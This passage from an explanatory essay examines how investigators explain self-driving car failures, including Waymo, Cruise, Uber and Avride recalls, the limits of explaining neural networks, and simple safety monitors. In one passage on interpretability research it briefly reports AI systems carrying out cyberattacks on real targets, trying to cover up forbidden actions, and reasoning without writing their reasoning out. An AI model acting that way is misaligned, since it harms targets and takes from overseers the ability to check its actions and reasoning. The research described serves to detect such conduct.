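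Exponent's account answers question 2 in detail and partly answers question 3, since the software has less evidence of what it has hit when the person is out of the lidar's view. The press accounts do not explain why the software interpreted the remaining evidence as a side collision.

The internal investigation could not fully answer even question 1. Fortune (2024) reported that investigators reconstructed nearly every detail of the accident but could not establish exactly what Cruise's remote assistance team saw that evening. Even a complete log of the car's actions cannot settle this unless the company also records what appears on its remote workers' screens.

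No repair was ever tested in driverless service. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the accident, and the company had not resumed that service when General Motors ended the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Recent investigations of Tesla and Avride

Investigators have publicly established much less about the newer cases. In *NTSB Investigators Confirm Tesla Driver Overrode Full Self-Driving System In Fatal Crash*, Campbell (2026) reported in July that the board had found that the driver had overridden the software. Despite its name, Full Self-Driving is only a driver-assistance system. A record of the system's status and the driver's use of the pedals and steering wheel is enough for such a finding.

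The override shows who was in control, which answers only part of question 1. A driver may override the system deliberately, to correct its mistake, or accidentally, by pressing the wrong pedal. Investigators could tell which happened if they had the path that the software was planning just before the driver intervened. The Benavides trial over an earlier Tesla crash showed that an override does not settle liability either. NHTSA is also investigating the 2026 crash. Since the finding identifies no fault in the software, there is no remedy to judge yet.

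Avride, a company that tests robotaxis in Texas, had 16 reported crashes in Dallas and Austin, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. One person suffered a minor injury. NHTSA opened an evaluation on 6 May 2026. According to The Machine Record, a register of incidents with automated machines, the agency said the cars changed lanes into the path of other vehicles or directly into them, did not slow down for slow or stopped vehicles, and hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. NHTSA said this might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". Avride replied that its rate of incidents per distance driven had steadily fallen.

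On 20 August, NHTSA received Avride's recall of 223 vehicles, all of which were due to get an update by the end of that month. According to the recall notice, the older software may change lanes, merge or veer without yielding or keeping a safe distance. This answers question 1 by describing what the cars did, but it does not identify which part of the system went wrong. The description fits the lane changes well but fits a failure to brake for a stopped vehicle much less well, so it is unclear whether the update was meant to prevent all three kinds of crash.

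It is also too early to judge the update. Sixteen crashes are a small sample, and crash counts leave out software failures where a monitor took over in time. How often monitors had to intervene before and after the update would be a better measure.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has published a more specific diagnosis. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them. NHTSA opened an evaluation on 17 October in response to media reports, according to its *ODI Resume* (2025). A video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a bus while children were getting off.

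Some of the evidence came from cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, which photograph vehicles passing an extended stop arm. The school district documented 19 violations by Waymo cars. Waymo also had its own monitoring data, and in October its engineers analysed why these violations were becoming more frequent.

Waymo explained the malfunction in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form a manufacturer completes for a recall. The cars had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The feature had not caused the malfunction until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path.

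This answers question 2. The prediction stage produced a wrong conclusion, and the planner gave it priority over the duty to remain stopped. This also partly answers question 4 by identifying the release that introduced the problem. Question 3 remains open because Waymo did not explain why the new method classed a stationary car as blocking a stationary bus. Waymo also left the form's separate field for the cause empty.

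Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall, for 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. The fix changed the planner's priorities so that the need to avoid blocking another vehicle no longer outweighed the need to stay stopped for a school bus. Waymo also reported other improvements to the cars' behaviour around school buses but did not describe them. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to the fault.

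The violations continued, and by mid-January 2026 the Austin school district had counted 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. In November, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo cars to determine what caused the incidents and whether the recall had adequately fixed the problem. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

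The timing of the incidents is weaker evidence against the fix than it seems. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, while about nine months of school passed between the fix and the query. If there were 20 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second, 60 per cent would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen by two thirds. A fair comparison would also have to allow for changes in the size of the fleet and the number of school buses it encountered.

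Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. This is weak evidence of success, because a citation requires a camera or witness and an authority that acts on the report, and schools were closed for much of the summer.

One of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on the opposite side of the road. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent Waymo's remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

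The exchange with the remote worker was on record in this case, unlike in the Cruise investigation. It shows that a person gave the software wrong information, which answers much of question 2. Investigators would still have to find out why the software needed human input, what the worker could see and why the software accepted the answer. The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the board has not yet determined the probable cause.

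### Waymo on closed roads

Waymo's other recalls in 2026 provide less information about causes. In May it recalled software because a car that detected a potentially impassable flooded lane on a faster road might slow down but not stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) implies that perception had worked and that the error came later. Waymo's immediate response was an interim remedy.

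In June Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). According to NHTSA, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on an update that would detect construction zones and avoid entering them. The planned update is only weak evidence that the old software did not recognise the zones reliably, since better detection might help even if the original error was in the planner.

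The incidents resumed in the autumn. Waymo reported eight in which cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November 2026, and three more on 9 November. The next day another car tried to get past police who were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway trips nationwide.

Later that month Waymo filed two recalls on the same day, each covering 4,488 cars, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One concerned cars that did not stay stopped when a police officer used hand signals to hold them, and Waymo had already updated the software. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and at the end of November Waymo's only remedy was still to keep the cars off freeways. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane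 incidents.

The public record is enough to answer only question 1 for both faults. The closed-lane recall also raises doubts about the June recall. If Waymo had installed the planned update before putting its cars back on freeways, the update was not good enough; otherwise, the incidents don't test the repair. The software version in each car would show which happened.

### Why a remedy can fail

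An explanation of a malfunction implies that correcting the cause will prevent the malfunction from recurring. A remedy tests this prediction, often more severely than a laboratory can, because thousands of cars then meet situations that nobody planned. If the malfunction recurs, the diagnosis may have been wrong, it may have missed a second cause of the same behaviour, or the repair may not have worked as intended.

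Waymo could distinguish these possibilities for the school buses. According to Waymo, the cars drove on because the software classified them as blocking a priority vehicle. Engineers can replay the incidents from before the fix on the old software with this classification forced to "not blocking". If the replay still produces a decision to drive on, something else must have caused that decision. They can also run the repaired software on the same recordings and check the logs of the newer incidents for the same classification.

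| Reason for the failure | Old incidents, conclusion forced to "not blocking" | Old incidents, repaired software | Logs of new incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis | Car still drives on | Car probably still drives on | No consistent link between the conclusion and driving on |
| Incomplete diagnosis | Car stays stopped | Car stays stopped | Car drives on without concluding that it is blocking anyone |
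| Poor repair | Car stays stopped | Car drives on in at least some cases | Car concludes that it is blocking someone and drives on |

A replay is enough to check whether the software commands the car to set off, but engineers would need a re-simulation to check that the car stays stopped until the bus retracts its arm.

The columns can also differ. A repair might work on every old recording but fail in a new situation, such as when two buses stop one behind the other. The new logs would then show the same wrong conclusion as before, and the repair would be at fault even though it had passed the test. Before blaming the diagnosis or the repair, engineers should confirm that the car was running the repaired software and that a later release had not reintroduced the fault.

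The January incident in Austin supports the idea that the diagnosis was incomplete. The remote agent's wrong answer is enough to explain why the car drove on, without any conclusion about blocking the bus. Waymo's explanation of the September incidents may still be correct, but it does not cover every way its cars can pass a school bus. One incident cannot show what caused the rest, and NHTSA has not yet published its findings on them.

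Engineers could check the original diagnosis further by running the old recordings on the last version before the August release. If the cars stay stopped with that version and drive on with the August release, the change between the versions caused the failure. To blame the prediction method in particular, they would have to put the old method into the new version and leave everything else unchanged.

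### When a remedy succeeds

When a company changes several things at once, as Uber did after the Tempe crash and Waymo did with its school-bus update, a good result does not show which change was responsible. A company could install the changes one at a time on different cars, but it would be hard to justify withholding a promising safety fix for a cleaner experiment. Re-running the old incidents with each change separately avoids this problem.

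A remedy may also be so broad that it would work whatever the cause. Keeping Waymo's cars off freeways protects people by preventing the cars from entering closed freeway lanes, whether the fault was in their cameras, map or planner. The remedy therefore provides no evidence about the cause.

Even a targeted repair tests only part of an explanation. If Waymo's change of priorities had stopped every violation, this would have confirmed that the cars would not have driven past a bus without putting clearing the way first. It would not have explained why the prediction method wrongly predicted that they were in the way. That error could continue unnoticed and cause a different problem wherever the planner still relies on the same prediction.

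Rare malfunctions also require patience. If incidents happen independently of one another, and a repair has no effect, the probability of seeing none at all is

P(none) = e^(−λ)

where λ is the number expected in that period. The probability falls below 5 per cent once λ reaches 3. Waymo's 12 citations fell within 51 days, from 25 September to 14 November 2025, which is about 3.3 in two weeks. Two ordinary school weeks without a citation would therefore have been fairly strong evidence of an improvement, with only a 4 per cent chance of happening if the fix had done nothing. If a fault causes one crash a year, the same test takes three years.

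The calculation assumes that the cars drive as much as before and in similar places, and that someone would notice an incident. When Uber's cars returned to the road at no more than 25 mph, they drove less than before and in different kinds of places. A company can assess a repair faster by counting near misses or by testing the repair on many recorded encounters, including ones in which nothing went wrong.

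### What companies know and what they publish

Companies may know more about their malfunctions than they have made public. A company that has the logs, the weights and the software can run tests that never appear in a recall report. Waymo, for example, may know exactly why its prediction method went wrong. It told NHTSA that it owns all the cars in its recalls, and it can see which software each one runs. On the recall form, a company describes the defect and how it will repair it, which it can do without publishing an analysis of its network.

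Regulators may know more than they release, too. NHTSA sent Waymo a formal information request in December 2025, while the first evaluation was under way. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the agency kept the total number of incidents confidential in its summary of the new query. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate incident rates before and after the fix to see whether it helped.

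In the Cruise case, the car's log held the data from the start, but the regulator did not at first have the full account. California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Cruise of failing to disclose, in a meeting the morning after the accident, that the car had moved forward and dragged the woman. Cruise cited this accusation when it released the reports it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel had examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the published version of Exponent's technical report has passages blacked out.

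In Tempe the NTSB depended on Uber as well. A senior Uber manager and a Volvo engineer belonged to the group that examined the automation, and Uber provided the playback and ran the test of the new software. The board could check Uber's statements against the recorded data and video, which is a real safeguard, but Uber still decided how to run the new version. Appicharla warns that studies of an accident can use only what investigators managed to obtain, and that knowing the outcome makes people overestimate what others should have foreseen. Readers of the Tempe timeline can easily make this mistake, because they know that the changing labels all refer to a woman with a bicycle and may forget that the software lacked this information.

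The table covers what has become public. "Part of 4" means that the record gives some reasons why the company built the system as it did, but not a full account of its decisions.

| Case | Cause according to the public record | Questions answered | Result of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Software discarded earlier positions when the class changed, then delayed braking | 1, 2, part of 3, much of 4 | New version would have braked in time, in Uber's own test |
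| Cruise, 2023 | Software took a frontal impact for a side collision and pulled over | Nearly all of 1, 2, part of 3 | No test in driverless service |
| Tesla, 2026 | Driver had overridden the system | Part of 1 | No remedy to judge |
| Avride, 2026 | Cars changed lanes or merged without yielding; reason not public | 1 | Update due by 31 August; effect not yet known |
| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | New prediction method led cars to conclude that they were blocking a priority vehicle | 1, 2, part of 4 | Violations continued, at least one from a different cause |
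| Waymo, closed freeway lanes, 2026 | Cars entered closed lanes and drove on; reason not public | 1 | Incidents recurred after the June recall; no repair by the end of November |
| Waymo, police hand signals, 2026 | Cars did not stay stopped; reason not public | 1 | Software updated before the recall; effect not yet known |

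## Why a full explanation is out of reach for some applications

Companies could fill many gaps in the public record by publishing their logs and analyses. Some gaps would remain even then, because nobody can give a full explanation of a large network, in the strict sense of one that meets three demands:

- It is faithful for every input, including inputs that nobody has tried.
- It is complete down to the causes, so it covers how the network computes its outputs (question 3) and why training made it that way (question 4).
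- It is short enough for a person to follow.

Together, the weights, training data and training program nearly meet the first two demands, but nobody could read them. The sentence "the detector mistakes dark coats for posts at dusk" is short, but it is false for some dark coats and does not give the cause.

### Short explanations leave something out

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that any separate explanation of a black-box model must be wrong for some inputs. If it matched the model on every input, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong for one input in ten, and an investigator may not know whether the accident involved one of those inputs.

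An explanation can match a system's output on all the test data and still be wrong about the cause. Rudin gives the example of a program that predicts reoffending from age and criminal record. Because both are correlated with race in the data, a rule based on race could imitate the program fairly well, even though the program never uses race. Similarly, the explanation "the car slows down when it detects brake lights" might fit every recorded drive even if the network responds only to the shrinking gap to the vehicle ahead.

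Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves a limit on how short an exact explanation can be. The proof uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function. If the shortest program for a detector has K bits, any explanation with fewer than K bits must differ from the detector on at least one input. Otherwise the explanation would be a shorter program for the same function, which contradicts the definition of K.

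An exact description of a model can be long even if the model has only 20 yes/no inputs. Such a model can receive 2^20, or about 1.05 million, combinations of inputs and could give either answer to each, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible models. At most 2^(k+1) − 1 of them can be described in k bits or fewer, so nearly all need a description of about a million bits. At 8 bits a character and 2,000 characters a page, that is about 65 pages.

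Trained networks are far more regular than a function picked at random, so their shortest descriptions may be much shorter than this argument suggests. The weights set an upper limit on that length. Ten million weights of 16 bits each would fill 10,000 pages, but a description of the function they compute might need far fewer. No general method can calculate K, so the theorem cannot be used to work out how long an exact explanation of a particular detector would have to be. Even a short program can be hard to understand, since a few lines of code can scramble their inputs so thoroughly that nobody can predict the result.

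Rao also shows that for functions whose output changes at a limited rate, the length of an explanation can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. One way to describe such a function is to list its values on a grid. For the 26 by 8 pixels that the woman in the dusk accident occupied, with ten brightness levels per pixel, the list would contain 10^208 values.

According to Rao, local explanations can be much simpler because they only have to be accurate for inputs close to the one in question. In a network built entirely from units like max(0, 2a − 3b), the output near almost any recorded image is exactly a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. But for a colour image of 960 by 540 pixels, this sum has about 1.6 million terms, and a little camera noise may be enough to make it invalid. An investigator who wants a readable explanation of one accident still has to give up some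 accuracy or cover an even narrower range of inputs.

Rao concludes that no regulation can demand unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error all at once. This counts against laws that require a complete explanation of every system, but it doesn't rule out a law that requires an answer to a specific question about a specific crash.

### The smallest set of inputs that fixes the output

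Some much more modest explanations are also hard to compute. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies the "sufficient reason", a set of inputs that guarantees the model's output whatever values the other inputs take. This is stricter than the sufficient explanation of a crash, which only has to reproduce the failure when the other objects are absent.

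In a linear model, the smallest sufficient reason is easy to find. Suppose a car adds 4 points if the camera reports an obstacle, 3 if the radar does, 2 if the lidar does and 1 if the obstacle is moving, and brakes at 5 points or more. In the recorded case, all three sensors report a stationary obstacle, which makes 9 points. The computer adds the contributions from largest to smallest, counting the remaining inputs as zero, until the total reaches at least 5. The camera alone guarantees only 4 points, but the camera and radar together guarantee 7, so their two reports are enough to make the car brake, whatever the other inputs are.

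A decision tree reaches its output through a series of yes/no tests. The tests along the path it took form a sufficient reason, meaning that their results guarantee the output whatever the other inputs are, but a smaller set may also be sufficient. Finding the smallest is NP-hard, so every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the tree. For a neural network, even checking whether a proposed set of inputs is sufficient is hard, because the computer may have to try every combination of the remaining inputs.

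The table gives Barceló and colleagues' results for models with yes/no inputs. They used decision diagrams, a more general form of decision tree. "Fast" means computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The other entries are classes of problems for which no fast method is known. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones.

| Question | Linear model | Decision diagram | Neural network |
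|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that alters the output? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Does a given set of inputs fix the output? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set that fixes the output? | Fast | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many combinations of the others give a "yes"? | #P-complete | Fast | #P-complete |

Neural networks are at least as hard to explain as the other models on every question, while linear models and decision diagrams each do better on one question. A finer analysis by Barceló and colleagues suggests that deep networks are harder to explain than shallow ones. Later research uses the same framework. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) repeats the results for decision trees and neural networks, *Additive Models Explained* (2025) examines models that add up a separate function of each input, and *What makes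 an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) examines groups of models that decide together.

These results concern the hardest cases, so a particular detector might be easier to explain. They also measure computing time, not human understanding. A linear model with a million weights counts as "fast" in the table, although nobody could read it. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that theirs is the right definition of interpretability.

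Even a small area of an image can have too many possible variations to test. Suppose an engineer fixes 108 of the woman's 208 pixels and lets each of the other 100 be black or white. This gives about 1.3 × 10^30 combinations, which would take a computer 40 million billion years to test at a million images a second. Random sampling gives an approximate answer quickly. If 1,000 random combinations all keep the label "post", the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.3 per cent of all combinations would change it. But random black and white pixels do not look like a coat, and the few combinations that do may be among those that change the label.

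### Trying every version of a scene

A search over objects grows in the same way. With 20 removable objects, a scene has 2^20 versions, or about 1.05 million. At 10 seconds per simulation, one machine needs about 121 days to try them all. With 30 objects, it needs about 340 years.

| Removable objects | Versions of the scene | One machine | 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 32,768 | 3.8 days | 5.5 minutes |
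| 20 | 1.05 million | 121 days | 2.9 hours |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 340 years | 124 days |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 348,000 years | 348 years |

A company with a large data centre could therefore search a scene with 20 objects completely, and one with 30 if the accident were important enough. If the simulator's results vary and each version needs ten runs, these times increase tenfold. At this speed, the guided search of Elimelech and colleagues would typically take a little over an hour for 15 obstacles, but it is not guaranteed to find the smallest explanation every time.

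The table also covers only one kind of change. If each of the 20 objects can be absent or stand in any of ten positions, the scene has 11^20 versions. Engineers can test any one of them, but one machine would need more than 200 trillion years to test them all.

### From a threshold to an end-to-end driver

How much an investigator can explain depends on the application. The next table shows which questions they can answer fully if the manufacturer has kept a complete log, the software and its training data.

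| Application | 1. What did it do? | 2. Which part erred? | 3. Why that output? | 4. Why built or trained so? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed braking threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the developers recorded their reasons |
| Small decision tree | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the developers can also account for the choice of data |
| Camera-based detector | Yes | Yes | In part | In part |
| End-to-end driver | Yes | Only that it was the network | In part | In part |

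A car might use a fixed threshold and brake whenever a collision is less than 1.5 seconds away. If it did not brake at 1.6 seconds, this rule is the full answer to question 3. The answer to question 4 still depends on the developers' account, as it did for Uber's braking delay in Tempe.

A small tree trained on data is almost as easy to explain. Developers can remove any training example, retrain the tree in seconds and compare the results exactly. This advantage shrinks as the tree grows, and Samek and Schmid point out that decision trees become hard to interpret when they include many variables. A tree with 20 levels can have more than a million end points. But each decision passes through at most 20 tests, so an investigator could still read the explanation of one accident, even though nobody could take in the whole tree.

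Neither simple model checks whether its inputs are correct. If a camera-based detector supplies the wrong distance for the 1.5-second rule, a complete explanation of the rule does not fully explain the resulting accident.

### Should developers avoid black boxes?

Rudin wants developers to build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes, so that the model's own calculation is the explanation. Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. For example, on data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use and that draws on more than 130 factors.

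Rudin also argues that a readable model can end up more accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by 1 per cent at most. The researchers gained much more by interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how it was produced.

By contrast, Bahlmann and colleagues argue that better explainability usually reduces performance and takes considerable extra work, especially if the system must also perform well in rare traffic situations or if laypeople must understand the explanations. The two positions are compatible, since a loss that usually occurs may still be avoidable, but they lead to different advice. Bahlmann and colleagues want developers to weigh the benefit against the drawbacks in each case, while Samek and Schmid advise them to check first whether a simple, transparent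 model would be enough.

Rudin's strongest evidence for interpretable models comes from tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or the number of earlier arrests. A camera image consists of pixels, which have no such meaning individually. An investigator could follow every step of a decision tree that tests whether pixel 412,007 is brighter than 0.3 and still learn nothing about pedestrians. A rule list that works well for criminal records is therefore little evidence that developers can replace a pedestrian detector with an interpretable model.

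For images, Rudin points to prototype networks, which compare parts of a picture with parts of training images. One such network classified a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resembled those of sparrows in the training data. These networks were about as accurate as the black boxes from which researchers had derived them. In the dusk accident, a prototype detector might have shown that the woman's coat resembled a post in a particular training image. That would be a much better answer to question 3 than a heat map, and it would give engineers a training image to examine for question 4. But a neural network still calculates the resemblance, and the prototype does not explain why the network rated the coat and the post as similar.

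Classifying a bird in a photograph is also much easier than finding every road user in a stream of images from several cameras. "About as accurate" may not be good enough. Suppose a black-box detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and an interpretable one misses two. In a fleet that passes a million pedestrians a day, the interpretable detector would miss 100 more people a day. Better explanations would have to prevent more errors than that to justify the change.

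Rudin expects, on theoretical grounds, that accurate interpretable models exist in many fields. A finite data set usually allows many different models with similar accuracy, and if there are enough of them, people can probably understand at least one. For driving, this argument weakens as safety requirements rise, because fewer models will handle rare cases well enough.

Rudin's argument is more convincing for the planner of a modular car. An object list is a table with meaningful columns, such as class, distance and speed, so developers could try an interpretable planner even if the detector stays a black box. Readable rules can still be bad. Uber's software, for example, had a bad rule for discarding earlier positions, but investigators could identify it and Uber could change it.

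Neither side gives measurements for camera-based driving. Rudin's examples come mainly from medicine, criminal justice, energy and finance, and Bahlmann and colleagues cite a textbook for their claim. Rudin proposes that organisations introducing a black box must report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. This would be a sensible rule for carmakers, because it would replace the general dispute with figures for each part of the car. Rudin's stronger proposal, to ban a black box wherever an equally good interpretable model exists, is hard to apply without such figures.

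### A simple monitor around a learned driver

Developers can also leave the driving to a network and add a separate safety monitor simple enough to explain fully. The monitor might apply one rule, which is to brake fully if an obstacle in the car's path is closer than

v × t + v²/(2a) + m

Here v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes respond, a the deceleration and m a safety margin. At 50 km/h, with a delay of 0.1 seconds, a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared and a margin of 2 metres, the limit is 15.5 metres.

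Suppose the car in the dusk accident had such a monitor and it measured distance by lidar, without classifying the obstacle. The woman stepped out 30 metres ahead, so the car would have reached the limit after just over a second, almost half a second before the original software braked. If she was in its path by then, the car would have stopped 2 metres short of her, even though the detector still classified her as a post. The log could record the reason for braking in one line.

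The explanation is just as clear when the monitor fails. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, the same rule would start braking too late, and the car would hit her at about 32 km/h. An investigator could trace the collision to the assumed deceleration within minutes. Engineers could also have found the weakness before the accident, because the rule has so few inputs that they could check it over its whole range.

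The monitor lets an investigator explain only the monitor's own actions. In the successful case, the investigator would still not know why the detector output "post", and the network might make the same mistake in a situation where the monitor cannot help. The monitor also depends on lidar data. If developers use a learned model to decide which lidar points belong to a real obstacle, part of the monitor becomes a black box too.

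A rule about distance also does not help when the danger is not an obstacle ahead. It would not have stopped Waymo's cars from using a free lane to pass school buses. Developers could add a rule to wait while a bus's red lights are flashing, but the car would need a camera and probably a neural network to recognise the lights. The more traffic law the monitor covers, the more it depends on the same kind of perception as the system it is supposed to check.

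A monitor that brakes for every obstacle will sometimes brake for a plastic bag, and the car behind may hit the braking car. This gives developers a reason to relax the rule, as Uber did by delaying braking. Volvo's emergency braking system could have acted as an independent monitor in Tempe if it had been on.

Bahlmann and colleagues suggest a monitor that would detect unfamiliar situations and wrong decisions early, so that engineers can analyse them before an accident happens. A simple braking monitor could do some of this. If the car saved its camera images and internal state at each intervention, engineers would have a record of near misses, but they would learn only of errors that brought the car too close to something.

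### Attempts to explain whole networks

The most ambitious attempts to explain whole networks concern language models. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand the mechanisms of these models fully, by breaking them into components that people can interpret and describing how the components produce behaviour. Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team had shifted its focus over the previous year to work that should help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside research that describes models at other levels of abstraction.

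A model's written reasoning is becoming less informative. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so the team wants methods that inspect internal activity directly. There is also a growing need to investigate incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey writes that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" or which circumstances drove its decision. Those are versions of question 3 about a single event, and the team is pursuing them without waiting for a complete account of the network.

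Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to solving specific problems and measuring progress by experiment. These decisions about priorities do not prove that a full explanation is impossible, and a network in a car is much smaller than a leading language model. Still, two of the best-known groups in the field no longer treat a full explanation as their main goal, so a carmaker should not build its safety case on having one soon.

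The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, still works from the learned algorithm itself but aims to produce a numerical estimate instead of a readable account. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes how ARC hopes researchers would monitor training to detect structure as it forms in the network. They would use that structure to estimate how often the network will fail catastrophically, without needing to observe a failure first, and then train the network to reduce the estimate.

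For a detector, such an estimate might be the probability that it labels a pedestrian at dusk as a post. When failures are rare, testing alone requires many encounters. To be 95 per cent confident that a detector fails less than once in a million encounters, engineers need about three million independent encounters without a failure. An estimate from the network's structure could avoid much of this testing, but Winer describes a research programme, not a finished tool. Even a correct estimate would describe the detector as a whole and would not explain why it failed to recognise this woman.

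## When a partial explanation is enough for engineers, regulators and courts

People rely on animals, machines and other people whose decisions they cannot explain. Samek and Schmid give the example of a guide dog. Its owner does not know in detail how the dog recognises a zebra crossing, but can trust that its trainers prepared it well and that it will work reliably. They add that people often explain even their own decisions poorly. A driver who brakes too late may honestly say "I didn't see her" without knowing why, and courts have long judged such drivers.

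*Trust in AI* (2022) argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, and that interacting with the system as a black box is both necessary and sufficient. One of its examples is the electrocardiogram machine, which doctors trust without knowing how it works.

However, a guide dog's mistake affects one owner, while every car in a fleet may run the same program. Suppose a detector makes a dangerous mistake once in 10 million kilometres. Someone who drives 15,000 km a year would take about 667 years to cover that distance. A fleet of 4,000 robotaxis, each driving 300 km a day, would cover it in just over eight days, so the same unexplained mistake would recur about 44 times a year.

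*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) compares AI systems with working animals and points out that even rigorously trained, highly reliable animals can act unpredictably. But a guide dog's owner can hold it back if it steps off the kerb at the wrong moment, while a driverless car may have nobody on board to intervene. People also have a fair idea of what distracts a dog, such as food or another dog, but few would have guessed that a sticker on a speed sign could make a car accelerate.

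But identical software is also easier to test, because a result from one copy applies to every copy, whereas a trainer has to test each dog. After the dusk accident, engineers could run the detector on thousands of images of pedestrians in dark clothes to learn how often it returns "post" and which inputs trigger the mistake, without understanding the inner computation. The fleet argument is therefore a reason for an explanation to cover more than one accident, but not a reason for it to be complete.

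### What each user has to decide

An explanation is adequate if it is good enough for the decision its user has to make. The table applies this test to the dusk accident.

| User | Decision | Questions | Adequate explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | What to change | 1, 2, part of 3, often 4 | The detector mistakes people in dark coats for posts in low light, and training on more such images reduces the error |
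| Regulator | Whether the other cars may keep driving, and whether a repair is good enough | 1 and 2 for the whole fleet | How often the error occurs, under what conditions, and whether the repaired software still makes it |
| Safety investigator | What to recommend to prevent similar accidents | All four, as far as possible | The engineer's explanation, and why tests before the launch missed the error |
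| Insurer | Whether to pay, and whether to recover the money from someone else | 1, then 2 | The software was driving and braked late because of a detector error |
| Injured person | Whom to claim from, and whether the claim can succeed | 1, and more if the law requires proof of a defect or negligence | The software was driving, and earlier braking would have prevented the injury |

An engineer can stop looking for causes once a repair works and tests have shown under what conditions it works. If a retrained detector recognises people in dark coats in thousands of new scenes, the engineer may never learn why the old one classified such a person as a post. But stopping too early is risky, as the repeated school-bus violations after Waymo's recall showed.

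A regulator needs less evidence to take cars off the road than to let them back on. Repeated dangerous behaviour is reason enough to suspend a fleet, even if nobody knows the cause. Before lifting the suspension, the regulator needs evidence that the repair has removed the danger. Knowing which part of the system failed helps to establish this.

Arnold and Perren expect that up to three official investigations of the same accident could run in parallel in Britain. The police would look for offences by the people involved, such as another driver. The regulator would check whether the car had met the safety claims on which its approval was based. The independent authority Arnold and Perren propose would look for lessons without assigning blame. They recommend that it initially investigate every collision involving a vehicle at Level 3 or above, and focus more on patterns across many accidents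 as data accumulate.

The blame-free investigator needs an answer to question 4 more than anyone else does. If the dusk accident happened because the developers had no test for dark clothing, other companies may lack one too, even if their networks are quite different. A recommendation to add the test could help them all, whereas an account of which internal values produced the label would help only the company that owns the network.

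For *Attention to Context Is What xAI Needs*, Patel (2026) interviewed 26 people, including pedestrians, drivers, legal experts, first responders and AI developers, about real crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot switched itself off shortly before the car hit a stationary emergency vehicle. Patel grouped what they wanted to know by the action it concerned, such as what the system perceived, how it steered and braked, whether it warned the driver before switching off, and how its designers had trained it. Patel concludes that an explanation must be technically accurate, but that whether it is adequate depends mainly on the recipient's situation and what they intend to do with it. This supports judging explanations by their use. But 26 interviews cannot establish what lawyers or first responders in general need, and asking people what they want to know does not test whether the answers would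 improve their decisions.

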